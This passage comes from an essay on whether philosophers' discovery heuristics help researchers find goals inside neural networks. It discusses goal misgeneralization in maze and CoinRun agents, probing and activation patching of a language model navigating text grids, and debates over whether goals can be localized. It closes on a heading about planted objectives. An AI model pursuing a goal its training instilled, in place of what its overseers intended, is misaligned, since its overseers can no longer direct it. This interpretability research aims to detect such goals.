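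| 2, deny | It represents colour and shape separately | Fits most of the choices |
| 2, substitute | It represents the object as a more general kind that includes similar objects | Fits the model's estimate that training on diamonds raises the value of circles |
| 2, cancel | Something in the maze masks part of the combination | Fits black goals. The walls were black too, and these agents relied on shape |
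| 3, deny | It does not move towards a match | Contradicts what the agents learned to do in training |
| 3, substitute | Something else guides its movement, such as which object is nearer | Cannot be the whole explanation, because with random positions neither object would be preferred overall |
| 3, cancel | A general reluctance to pursue anything outweighs a weak match | Fits the finding that agents ignored most objects |
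| 4, deny | Earlier training affects what it pursues | Fits the preferences that lasted from the first stage |
| 4, substitute | Something other than earlier training affects what it pursues, such as chance | Unknown, because there was only one agent for each course of training |
| 4, cancel | The last goal would take over, but an existing preference gets in the way | Fits the agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses |

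As in Lederberg's laboratory, a few variants are useless and several others fit the observations. Some of these could be true together, since an agent could represent colour and shape separately and also keep old preferences. A researcher would still have to work out which combinations to test.

The variants of the second sentence need a different kind of test, because Brown and Young observed only what the agents did. If the network represents colour and shape separately, patching the activations that represent an object's colour should change how the agent responds to colour but not to shape.

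### A variable hidden in the word "colour"

Two rows of the table have no result from Brown and Young, but an earlier study is relevant to both. Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they replaced that line with a red line and a yellow gem, the agents generally went to the gem, as if they had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze.

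Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a factor that fits "something often hides it." The original program shrank each picture before passing it to the network, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redesigned the maze to avoid this. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the difference in visibility was not the whole explanation.

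The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line but can see a yellow gem, so it will go to the gem even if it has no general preference for colour over shape.

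Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, changing only the random seed, which also determined the training mazes. When offered a red line and a green line, some agents preferred red, a similar number preferred green, and many had no strong preference. The strength of this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how much they preferred a yellow gem to a red line. So the choice of colour channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

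The seed can also produce rare behaviour. Of 512 agents that trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Results from individual agents in Brown and Young's study, such as the two that trained on red crosses and red diamonds, are therefore less reliable than the study's averages over many agents.

Someone who started from "the agent detects the object by its colour or its shape" could apply all of Cook's transformations and still miss the red, green and blue channels. Denial and substitution would only replace colour with shape or shape with colour. A scan could miss them too. If its colour axis lists red, green and yellow as three unrelated values, the grid doesn't show that yellow has something in common with each of the other two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead made lines and gems in all eight combinations of the three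 channels, with each channel fully on or off. On those axes, yellow differs from red only in the green channel, and from green only in the red channel.

Cook recognized that his list depended on his wording. If he had written "Transcription makes DNA more susceptible to mutation", the group would not have been tied to the idea that DNA has to open, but they might also have missed Thaler's suggestions, which came from thinking about openness. Even a complete list of variants for one wording can omit something important, because no wording includes everything that could matter. Only the third transformation lets in factors from outside the model, and it specifies just that something cancels the effect. To work out what that something is, a person has to know enough about cells to think of repair enzymes, or enough about image files to think of shrunken pictures.

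When the group was discussing the missing mutations, Lederberg suggested in an email that they describe the process in at least twice as much detail and then attack each step. With Cook's method, each added sentence produces three more variants. For the maze agents, a useful added sentence would be "The network receives colour as a single property". Denying it points to the three colour channels, but nobody would write it without first suspecting that it might be false.

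## Whether the heuristics describe, advise or prescribe

A researcher could follow Cook's method faithfully and never think of the colour channels. Whether that counts against the method depends on how we read it. If it describes how scientists reason, the failure doesn't count against it, because scientists miss things too. If it is a rule that scientists ought to follow, it needs a defence, because someone could obey it and still miss the channels. If it is advice, this is one failure, and we need to know how often the method helps. We can read localization, schema instantiation and the other heuristics in the same three ways.

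Darden calls her strategies "advisory" and does not claim that her list is complete or that any strategy on it will help in every case.

Darden has a historian's reason for not calling the heuristics descriptions. Early in her career she expected scientists' papers and notebooks to show how they had reached their ideas, but they rarely did. Thomas Hunt Morgan, a main architect of the theory of the gene, cleared out his files every five years. In *Viewing the History of Science as Compiled Hindsight*, she mentions another researcher who destroyed his notebooks when he retired, leaving historians to try to date a key discovery from what he had said in his classes. Even plentiful papers may not settle the matter. Historians still disagree about how Darwin used the analogy with selective breeding when he discovered natural selection. Asking the scientists is not much more reliable, since Dunbar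 found that they soon forgot most of their analogies.

Darden therefore proposes strategies that could have produced the changes that occurred. She took the phrase "compiled hindsight" from the AI researcher Doug Lenat. To compile hindsight, a philosopher searches the history of science for recurring types of problem and the types of theory that solved them, removes the details, and keeps the result for the next problem of that type. This produces conditional advice that a certain strategy might be fruitful for a certain type of problem.

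Bechtel and Richardson go further in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). They want an account of discovery that is "psychologically and historically realistic", and they treat decomposition and localization as psychological heuristics. Part of this claim concerns what scientists proposed, which is easier to check than what they privately thought. For example, Buchner published his hypothesis that a single enzyme carries out fermentation, so we know that he proposed a direct localization. We can use records like this to show that scientists often propose simple localizations first and complicate them later, but not to show that a heuristic produced the proposals.

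Even an accurate description of how people reason would not tell scientists what to do. For example, Darden (1997), in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, cites research showing that people tend to settle on one hypothesis before searching systematically for others, a realistic description that would make bad advice.

### Can there be rules for having ideas?

Popper thought that philosophers should not give such advice. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes, he wrote that the act of conceiving a theory seemed "neither to call for logical analysis" nor to be open to it. He thought that psychologists should study how a new idea occurs to someone, whether it is a musical theme or a scientific theory, and that philosophers should ask only whether the idea can survive tests. William Whewell had written in 1840 that every discovery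 begins with a "happy thought" that no maxim can guarantee, although he believed there were methods for developing the thought afterwards.

Defenders of heuristics agree that no procedure is certain to produce the right idea. Bruce Buchanan, who helped develop DENDRAL, trained as a philosopher of science when Popper's view dominated the field. He proposed that instead of seeking a method that yields true hypotheses, we look for efficient rules that yield plausible ones. Even if no rule guarantees success, one that finds the right structure for a molecule after a hundred candidates is better than one that takes ten thousand. We can make that comparison without psychology, so Popper was wrong to leave the whole subject to psychologists. Whether a heuristic works depends on the heuristic and the problem as well as the person who uses it.

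This reply assumes that a set of candidates to search already exists. Early discovery programs such as BACON depended on people to choose the relevant data and the form of law to look for. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson tried to describe the earlier stage, in which a scientist arrives at a type of hypothesis. In his schema, a scientist encounters surprising facts, notices that they would be unsurprising if a hypothesis of type H were true, and concludes that this type is worth developing. Critics objected that many hypotheses would explain the same facts, and that the schema starts only once somebody has thought of H.

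Darden's catalogue of theory types partly fills this gap, because a scientist can take H from a list of types that solved similar problems. That could explain how Burnet, who had Darwin's theory as a model, arrived at clonal selection, but not how Darwin arrived at natural selection, since he had no established selection theory to copy. Popper's objection therefore still has some force for the first theory of a new type.

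### Is "it could have worked" a recommendation?

Critics including the philosopher Marga Vicedo have asked what standing Darden's strategies have. The strategies don't report how scientists actually reasoned, and they lack the logical backing that Popper could claim for falsification, where a false prediction contradicts the theory that implies it. Darden accepts that the question is fair and answers that the strategies' standing depends on whether they solve problems, so somebody has to test them.

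She is right to concede this. The fact that a strategy could have led to one discovery is a weak reason to use it again, because it may fit only that case. Castle and Little could have explained the missing yellow mice by searching for an unstated assumption, or by using the rule "if some animals are missing, suppose that they died." But the second rule would have been useless for pink snapdragons, where no plants were missing.

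More cases help only if they include failures. Suppose that historians could examine 200 research projects, with these invented results:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that used a heuristic | 18 | 162 | 10% |
| Projects that did not | 2 | 18 | 10% |

A historian who read only about the 20 successes would find the heuristic in 90% of them and might well recommend it, although it made no difference.

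Darden partly avoids this mistake by studying failed theories too. Instructive theories failed for both evolution and antibodies, and comparing them with selection theories suggests when to try each type. Selection suits an unpredictable environment because the variants exist before anyone knows which will be useful. Instruction can be better when the requirements are stable and known in advance. For example, a factory making a part to fit another should work from measurements rather than make parts at random and keep the ones that fit. The last step of Darden's procedure is to refine these criteria as successes and failures accumulate.

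Another response is to catalogue the errors that heuristics cause. *Mechanism and Philosophy of Psychology* cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's list of 20 biases in reductionist heuristics, which covers both localization and experimental design. According to Wimsatt, the bias depends on where a researcher draws the system's boundary, and moving the boundary changes which simplifications seem acceptable. A researcher can therefore look for the bias by redrawing the boundary, for example by treating the agent and its maze as one system instead of studying the network alone.

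But the failures that historians study are also unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often a heuristic fails, though they can show how it fails. The template theory of antibodies is famous because leading immunologists believed it for years, while a localization that somebody tried for a month and abandoned may leave no record.

### Four ways to test a strategy

Darden describes four ways to find out whether a strategy works. The first is to give people problems in a psychology laboratory and record how they reason. Research on human reasoning has found that people settle on one hypothesis too early. This suggests that they need something like Lederberg's systematic scan, but it doesn't show that telling them to scan would help. Darden also warns that strategies suited to a laboratory exercise may not be adequate for real scientific problems.

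Another way to test the strategies is to teach them to students and see whether the students solve problems better. This would be the most direct test of whether the strategies work as advice, especially if a similar class went without the lessons. Darden recommends the strategies for science teaching, but she reports no results from such a trial and says a good one would be hard to design.

Philosophers can also watch scientists work on unsolved problems. Darden did this in Lederberg's laboratory and saw some of her strategies for resolving anomalies in use, though she notes that an observer may visit when little is happening. Dunbar observed four laboratories more systematically and counted how often scientists used analogies to form hypotheses. Neither study compared these scientists with others who worked without the strategies, so the studies are evidence that scientists use the strategies,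 but not that the strategies help them.

People may also use several strategies at once, perhaps without realizing it, which makes it hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. Darden's fourth method, writing a program, avoids this problem because researchers can remove one strategy, run the program again and see what changes.

Programs have produced the most evidence, but much of it is rediscovery. BACON found Kepler's third law, and KEKADA, a program that drew on studies of notebooks, modelled how the biochemist Hans Krebs responded to surprising results. Such programs show that a set of strategies is sufficient to reach a result, but their designers knew the result beforehand. Darden describes the difficulty from her attempts to program reasoning by analogy. A program finds the right analogy trivially if the programmer represents it too conveniently, but can't finish the task if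 there are too many possible analogies.

A program that finds something new is better evidence. MECHEM, by Raul Valdes-Perez, systematically searches for chemical reaction pathways that satisfy given constraints, and it found pathways that chemists had missed. This is a success for systematic search, but it is weaker support for advising a chemist to search systematically by hand, because much of the program's advantage comes from examining far more possibilities than a person can.

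The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the random and guided versions of TRANSGENE, Darden's program for repairing Mendel's theory. Darden judged the guided version more effective, but her team had also changed how the program represented genetics, so the two versions differed in more than strategy. DisMech's planned comparison of reasoning with and without disease diagrams would more directly test one of Darden's tools.

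Neural networks would make a fair trial of the heuristics much easier to run. Researchers can give many teams identical copies of one network, which they could never do with a historical discovery. If they have planted an objective in the network, they can also score each team's hypotheses against it. They would then only need to compare teams that use the heuristics with similarly skilled teams that don't.

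### Bringing the heuristics to neural networks

Several recent proposals apply the philosophy of mechanisms to networks without such a trial. Rabiza argues that researchers can explain a network by decomposing it, localizing operations in its parts and recomposing them, and supports the argument with two completed studies.

Cammarata and colleagues, for example, studied how an image classifier detects curves. They made pictures of what each neuron receives from earlier layers, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, and traced the connections back to the input. This led them to hypothesize that simple edge detectors feed line detectors and early curve detectors, which in turn feed the final curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this plan, and its curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. The hypothesis came from decomposition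 and localization, and building the network by hand checked it through recomposition.

In the other study, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to divide the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers also had one language model write a description of each feature and another predict the feature's activations from the description. The autoencoder therefore produced the candidate parts, the first language model produced hypotheses about what they represent, and the second model's predictions tested those hypotheses.

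Rabiza shows convincingly that the philosophers' vocabulary fits this research. But Rabiza applied it to two studies that had already succeeded, which is open to the hindsight objection again. The studies were also small, and neither was about a goal. Cammarata and colleagues explained a family of ten neurons in a network with at least five million parameters, and Rabiza acknowledges that larger systems may not decompose in the same way.

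*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues more broadly that philosophy can be "generative" and suggest new lines of research. It mentions the discovery strategies of Darden and Carl Craver only in a footnote, as something that might help researchers understand their own tools and perhaps inspire new ones. Its main text does give some practical advice on finding hypotheses, which is to study behaviour more closely by looking for unexpected behaviour in edge cases, patterns in how a model breaks down, and behavioural signs of particular algorithms. Moving the coin in CoinRun is an example of this kind of study.

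The paper's best evidence for philosophy's usefulness is research on introspection in language models. Early studies measured how accurately models reported on themselves. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model could be accurate without access to its internal states, because it has a lot of information about systems like itself. Long and several interpretability researchers then devised a test of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs does. In later experiments, researchers at Anthropic altered a model's internal states. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald then distinguished noticing a change from knowing what it is, and argued that the experiments had established only that the model noticed a change.

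In this case philosophers did generate hypotheses, though these were rival explanations of results researchers already had. They did so by drawing distinctions, not by following Darden's or Bechtel's heuristics. Another distinction in the paper could be even more useful for finding goals. Believing that a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, although both represent the same state of affairs. Similarly, a network might represent the cheese at a certain square because the cheese is there or because the network is heading there. Researchers could therefore look for what distinguishes the two cases, which they might not think to do if they had only found "the cheese feature".

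Hu and colleagues focus more on what researchers may conclude from their results. They propose six principles, numbered 0 to 5, and recommend returning to earlier ones as the evidence changes. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how far each principle helps generate hypotheses.

| Principle | Question for the researcher | Generates or checks? |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | How much of the result depends on the method? | Checks |
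| 1. Object of explanation | Is the right unit a neuron, a feature, a circuit or something larger? | Generates rivals at other levels |
| 2. Use | Does the network use the information it represents? | Checks |
| 3. Role | Which operation does the part perform? | Checks an operation that somebody has already proposed |
| 4. Organization | How do the parts depend on one another? | Generates possible arrangements, then checks them |
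| 5. Invariance | What stays the same across conditions or networks? | Checks, and may send the researcher back to principle 1 |

The principle about the object of explanation is a useful prompt because a method tends to fix the level at which researchers look. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read information about a task from population activity after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. Anyone who studied only selective neurons would have missed this. But other research found single units in an image network that had clear effects on its behaviour, so a larger unit of analysis is not always better. Hu and colleagues recommend testing the levels next to the starting level, which avoids an exhaustive search.

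They also describe a second kind of discovery, in which researchers use the mechanism inside a network to form a hypothesis about the subject it learned from. Studying a model trained on protein sequences, for instance, might suggest something new about proteins. Biologists would then need independent evidence, because the model may rely on a shortcut that doesn't exist in nature. These hypotheses are about the outside world, not about any goals the network may have.

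The principle about organization is probably the most productive for goals. In the experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement, each hemisphere might have maintained the plan by itself, both might have held it redundantly, or each might have depended on the other. Similarly, in the maze network, the position of the cheese might suppress the tendency to head for the corner, the two might add up, or a third part might choose between them. If the cheese's position suppresses the tendency, silencing the cheese-tracking channels should strengthen the activity that sends the agent to the corner. If the two add up, that activity should stay the same, and the agent should go to the corner because nothing else is pulling it away.

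## Whether a network's goal can be found as a part or an organization

Even if a researcher worked out which of these arrangements the maze network uses, they might not know what in it to call the goal. It could be the position of the cheese, whatever chooses between the cheese and the corner, or the whole arrangement. The answer depends partly on what we mean by saying that a network has a goal.

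### Three claims about a goal

The least demanding claim is about behaviour alone. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in identifying goal-directed behaviour by persistence, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find that course from different starting points. Their main example is a dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it. The beetle keeps its heading over stones and through grass, and gets away from the pile wherever it starts. On their theory, even a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed. We can therefore show that a system's behaviour has this pattern while knowing almost nothing about its mechanism.

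A stronger claim is that something inside the system represents a target and guides the system towards it. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set point, and turns on the heating when the room is colder. If someone raises the set point from 18 to 21 degrees, the room settles at a different temperature, while the thermometer and the switch work as before. The set point is a part that a researcher could find, read and change, so a thermostat is about the easiest possible case for localizing a goal.

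A bacterium swimming towards food is different. *E. coli* alternates between swimming roughly straight and tumbling, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. It compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Suppose that after each tumble it is equally likely to swim up or down the gradient, always at speed v, and that runs up the gradient last two seconds on average and runs down last one. In an average pair of runs it swims 2v up and v down in three seconds, so it drifts towards the food at a speed of

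(2v − v)/3 = v/3

No part of the bacterium represents where the food is, or how much would be enough, but we can still investigate why it goes there. If rising concentrations made the bacterium tumble more often, runs toward the food would last one second and runs away from it two, and the same sensors and flagella would carry it away from the food at v/3. The bacterium approaches food because of how its parts affect one another. If we hypothesize that a goal is an organization, we can therefore predict that changing a relation between parts will change the aim. Without such a prediction, saying that "the goal is in the organization" would add little to saying that we failed to find it in any part.

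The agent in CoinRun could have a goal in any of these senses.

| Claim | What it means for the CoinRun agent | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in behaviour | The agent gets to the end of the level from many starting points and despite many setbacks | It does so in levels with new layouts |
| Represented target | Some activations represent the end of the level, and the agent goes wherever they indicate | Changing these activations sends it elsewhere and leaves its other skills intact |
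| Organization | The connections between seeing and moving take the agent to the end, though nothing represents the end | Changing certain connections redirects it, and no part works like a set point |

### Inside the system or outside it

Bechtel and Richardson discuss another choice before even the simplest localization. The researcher has to identify the locus of control by deciding whether the system or its surroundings govern the behaviour. In research on respiration, for example, physiologists settled on the cell as the place to look for a mechanism. This is one of several "choice points" that lead to different explanatory models. Someone who wrongly places control inside a system may spend years looking for a part that isn't there.

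The dung beetle shows how easily this could happen. It steers by polarized light from the sky, but a biologist might suppose that it has a map of its surroundings in its brain. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that a stored map would be a poor design, since any mismatch with the real surroundings could send the beetle the wrong way, whereas light from the sky is available wherever it wanders. They add that knowing the beetle's neural anatomy doesn't help predict where it will go unless one also knows where the pile is and what is happening overhead.

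The sky provides a bearing, and the beetle's nervous system determines what the beetle does with it. An insect with a different brain could use the same light to walk in the opposite direction. Babcock and McShea agree that such internal mechanisms are necessary, but they think guidance comes from a larger structure, which they call a field, around the thing it guides. Sometimes that field is inside the organism. They compare a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. Only the second goes out because of her own wants, which Babcock and McShea locate in large patterns of neural activity that direct smaller centres of motor control. They count behaviour as agency to the extent that the fields guiding it are internal.

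A language model's aim can similarly come from its prompt or its weights. If a user prompts the model to reach a certain square, the prompt sets the target, as a hand on the dial sets a thermostat's, and the weights supply the tendency to follow instructions. An aim acquired in training should persist under prompts that don't mention it. A researcher can therefore vary the prompt and the model separately to see whether the aim changes with one or, as may well happen, with both.

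Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, provide a case where the two sources seem to compete. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move through small text grids and reach a square marked G in as few steps as possible. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 of these runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

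Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association interfered with the goal in the prompt. If so, part of the locus of control is in the weights. But in the prompt for these grids, they explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that applied this advice carelessly would go after useless keys too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could run the same grids with a prompt that describes the key as decoration. If the model still took a detour to get the key, its training would be the more likely source.

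### What has to be true for the heuristics to work

Suppose now that the locus of control is at least partly inside the network. The case for using the heuristics to find its goal has four premises:

1. The behaviour is a stable phenomenon.
2. The network divides into parts at some grain.
3. The goal corresponds to one of these parts or to how they are organized.
4. The researcher's store of schemas contains the right type of mechanism.

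If all four are true, a researcher who decomposes the network, localizes operations and tries known schemas has a reasonable chance of proposing the right hypothesis. Otherwise, the same procedure could produce a convincing but wrong hypothesis.

The grid experiments illustrate what the first premise requires. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their grids, and swapped the starting square with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did. This is good evidence that its behaviour did not depend on a quirk such as a preference for moving right. However, the share of its moves that were among the best available fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. This drop is probably due to limited ability and not to a weaker goal, but a researcher can't tell which from behaviour alone.

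A single name can also cover several phenomena. Ylikoski quotes a suggestion by Robert Cummins and colleagues that "the visual system" may be a collection of largely independent modules rather than a system, and that most of these modules guide quick actions and contribute nothing to the three-dimensional picture we consciously see. "The agent's goal" might likewise name tendencies that have little to do with one another. The maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner is an obvious candidate for this.

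The premise about parts is weaker than it may look. Autoencoders trained on the same activations can divide them differently, but a researcher needs only one division that helps explain the behaviour in question.

The premise about schemas is riskier, because none of the four schemas for goals described earlier quite fits the bacterium. The closest is a set of learned rules with no represented end. That schema predicts that redirecting the system will take changes to many separate responses, but reversing a single relation is enough to redirect the bacterium. A game-playing network with some memory could work in the same way. It might keep doing whatever had just made some quantity increase, and so reach the end of most levels without representing it. Someone who had only the four schemas would probably misclassify this network.

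The third premise can hardly be false in one sense, because everything a network does in a given situation depends on its parts and how they are connected. To be useful, the premise must also mean that a person can describe the relevant part or organization without describing the whole network, and that this part or organization would be different if the goal were different. Silberstein and Chemero argue that some explanations in neuroscience don't assign operations to parts. A network could therefore meet the trivial version of the premise without meeting these two conditions.

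### Could two observers disagree about a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject the useful version in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behaviour or from its internal states, and that a measurement shows only how well a certain formal model fits the system.

Part of their argument is about how finely to describe a goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze goes to the cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. More generally, they ask how we could tell a goal with n conditions from one with the same n conditions plus another.

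Rajcic and Søgaard also find odd results in a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a decision is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it optimizes some measure of success. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy for getting cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, we again can't tell whether the mouse is pursuing cheese or is indifferent to it. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the definition may avoid some of these results, depending on how one formalizes the situation, but they see its dependence on the formalization as the problem.

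A researcher can resolve some of these ambiguities by intervening. "The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees" and "the thermostat keeps its sensor at 20 degrees" usually describe the same behaviour, but holding a match near the sensor will show that the second description is right, whoever does it. Other ambiguities will remain because nothing in the system would settle them. If a network has never needed to distinguish cheddar from gouda, there may be no fact about which of them is its goal, and the right hypothesis would be the less specific one. The argument is therefore a reason to state goals no more precisely than the mechanism warrants, but it doesn't make every goal hypothesis a matter of opinion.

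Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent, so the agent's internal states need not completely encode it. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and its brain would then represent yellow things and not cheese. Their conclusion is true of the goal as an observer would describe it. But a researcher who found only a detector for yellow inside the mouse would have learned something the observer had missed, and could predict that the mouse will run to a lemon. Yellow is a good guide to cheese because of a fact about the maze, which examining the mouse will not reveal. A hypothesis about such an agent should state both what the agent responds to and what this has led to in the environments where it learned.

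Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice learning a task represent their progress through it at each step. They take this to show that the mice reach a goal without needing to represent it explicitly, which would put mice closer to the bacterium than to the thermostat. The finding is consistent with this interpretation, but progress has to be towards something, and finding cells that track progress doesn't show whether other cells represent the goal.

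### Reading a task from the weights

The argument most relevant to the third premise is multiple realizability, the idea that very different mechanisms can produce the same result. Two systems that both seek cheese may have nothing in common inside, and a single system might have several ways of seeking it. Rajcic and Søgaard use this argument against proposals to detect goals with a probe trained on examples. Such a probe can work on a new network only if the same goal looks similar across networks.

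Rajcic and Søgaard ran a small experiment to support the point. They generated two artificial tasks, each of which was to tell apart two groups of points drawn from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The means and variances differed between the tasks, and a linear classifier could separate the groups in both. They then trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of the tasks, and gave the trained weights to a second classifier to identify which task each network had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, the second classifier did no better than chance, whether it was linear or non-linear. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers they used could be the cause, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not directly encode goals.

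There is a simpler explanation if the networks had more than one layer. The smallest such network multiplies its input x by one weight, u, and then by another, v:

output = v × u × x

Suppose one task is to give an output with the same sign as x, and the other is to give an output with the opposite sign. Networks that learn the first task end up with weights u and v of the same sign, such as (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Networks that learn the second end up with weights of opposite signs, such as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If the starting weights are random, u and v are each positive about half the time on either task. Neither weight alone gives any information about the task, but their product always identifies it. A linear probe only adds up weights, so it cannot compute that product. A non-linear probe can, but in a larger network it would have to learn how a great many weights combine from at most 1,000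 examples.

In this toy network, the weights fully determine the task. The task is a matter of organization because it lies in the relation between two parts, not in any single part. Anyone can also identify it immediately by running the network on x = 1.

The explanation is different if the networks had only one layer, because the weights then directly set the boundary between the two groups of points. If the tasks had needed clearly different boundaries, the second classifier should have performed better than chance. Chance performance would suggest that many of the same boundaries worked for both tasks, in which case the trained networks had no important differences even though the tasks' data differed.

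Neither explanation tells us much about agents. A classifier sorts a point and stops, so it has no course to return to after a disturbance. It therefore lacks the persistence that even the simplest observer of the dung beetle would look for. In this experiment, "goal" means only the task the classifier was trained on. The experiment also used only the weights, whereas researchers studying an agent can examine its activations too.

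There is probably no pattern of weights that means "seeks cheese" in every network, which is a reason to doubt that a universal goal detector could work. Similarly, no single component is common to all clocks, which can keep time with a pendulum, a quartz crystal or a protein that inhibits its own gene. Biologists still worked out the fruit fly's clock, because they only had to explain one kind of clock. A researcher explaining one network likewise doesn't need a pattern that holds in every network.

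### A map inside a language model

The grid study is a more relevant test because it concerns a system that acts. Besides watching GPT-OSS-20B play, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations from just before and just after it reasoned about a move. Each probe took the activations and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding. They repeated this for every square to draw what they call the model's cognitive map.

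The activations contain information about the approximate locations of the agent and the goal. A small non-linear probe classified around 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It recognized 83–99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but only by also labelling several neighbouring squares as the goal. The single square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids.

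A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11 × 11 grids, from which Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The design of the probe doesn't support this. For any two labels, such as "goal" and "open", a linear probe compares the squares using a score of the form

score = w·a + px + qy + r

where a is the list of activations, x and y are the square's coordinates, and the other letters are constants that the probe learns. When the grid changes, only a changes, and it raises or lowers the score by the same amount at every square. The probe would rank the same squares as most goal-like in every grid, wherever the goal was. It had to fail, however simply the model encoded the position. A fairer comparison would train a linear probe to predict the goal's coordinates from the activations.

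A move that looks like a mistake may be sensible for an agent that is slightly wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on each map decoded from the model and compared them with the model's actual moves.

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of mistaken moves that were best on the decoded map |
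|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the real grid predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61.1% and 86.6% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. If the model used the decoded map to choose its moves, the map should have predicted them better than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking a single most likely square discards the model's uncertainty, and they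 found that the map did better when they allowed several candidate positions. But some improvement was to be expected, because more candidates make more moves count as correct.

They also tried to decode plans, using a probe that had to predict the model's next moves all at once so that it couldn't build a route from its own earlier guesses. From activations after reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% from activations before reasoning and 25% for guessing among four directions. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. The probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

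These figures are far above random guessing, which would get five moves right about once in a thousand tries. But random guessing is a weak standard because routes through a grid often repeat the same move, so a probe could do better just by predicting the same move five times. It is also unsurprising that the next move became easier to read after reasoning, since the model had usually chosen one in its written reasoning by then. The evidence for a plan several moves long is therefore modest, and much weaker than in the Sokoban network, where researchers could change the plan and the agent would follow the new one.

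Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that had different best moves because the agent or the goal was in a different place. They then patched the model's activations from one grid into its run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers at once could change it. They interpret this as evidence that the relevant information is spread across layers.

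That would fit a goal that is an organization, but the beetle suggests another reading. The text of the grid stays in the prompt while the model reasons, so a model with one altered layer can still get the original positions from the other layers. Like the beetle, it doesn't need an internal map. Patching every layer at the positions of the grid is then almost the same as showing the model a different grid, which would explain why the move changes. The model might compute the blurred map in its activations as a by-product and hardly use it.

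Even if the model did use a map, the map would not explain its goal, because a model told to avoid G might also represent G's position. To look for a target, a researcher could put two marked squares, G and H, in every grid and change only the sentence in the prompt that names the one to reach. If some activations depended on which square was named, and swapping them between prompts sent the agent to the other square, the model would have something like a set point. If no such swap worked but editing the sentence always did, the model would be more like the beetle, taking its direction from outside at every step.

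The experiment is possible because the aim is written in the prompt, where anyone can edit it. A goal acquired in training is not written in the prompt, so the nearest equivalent is to compare networks whose training gave them different goals. To do that, the researcher has to know what the goals are.

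## Tests on language models with planted objectives

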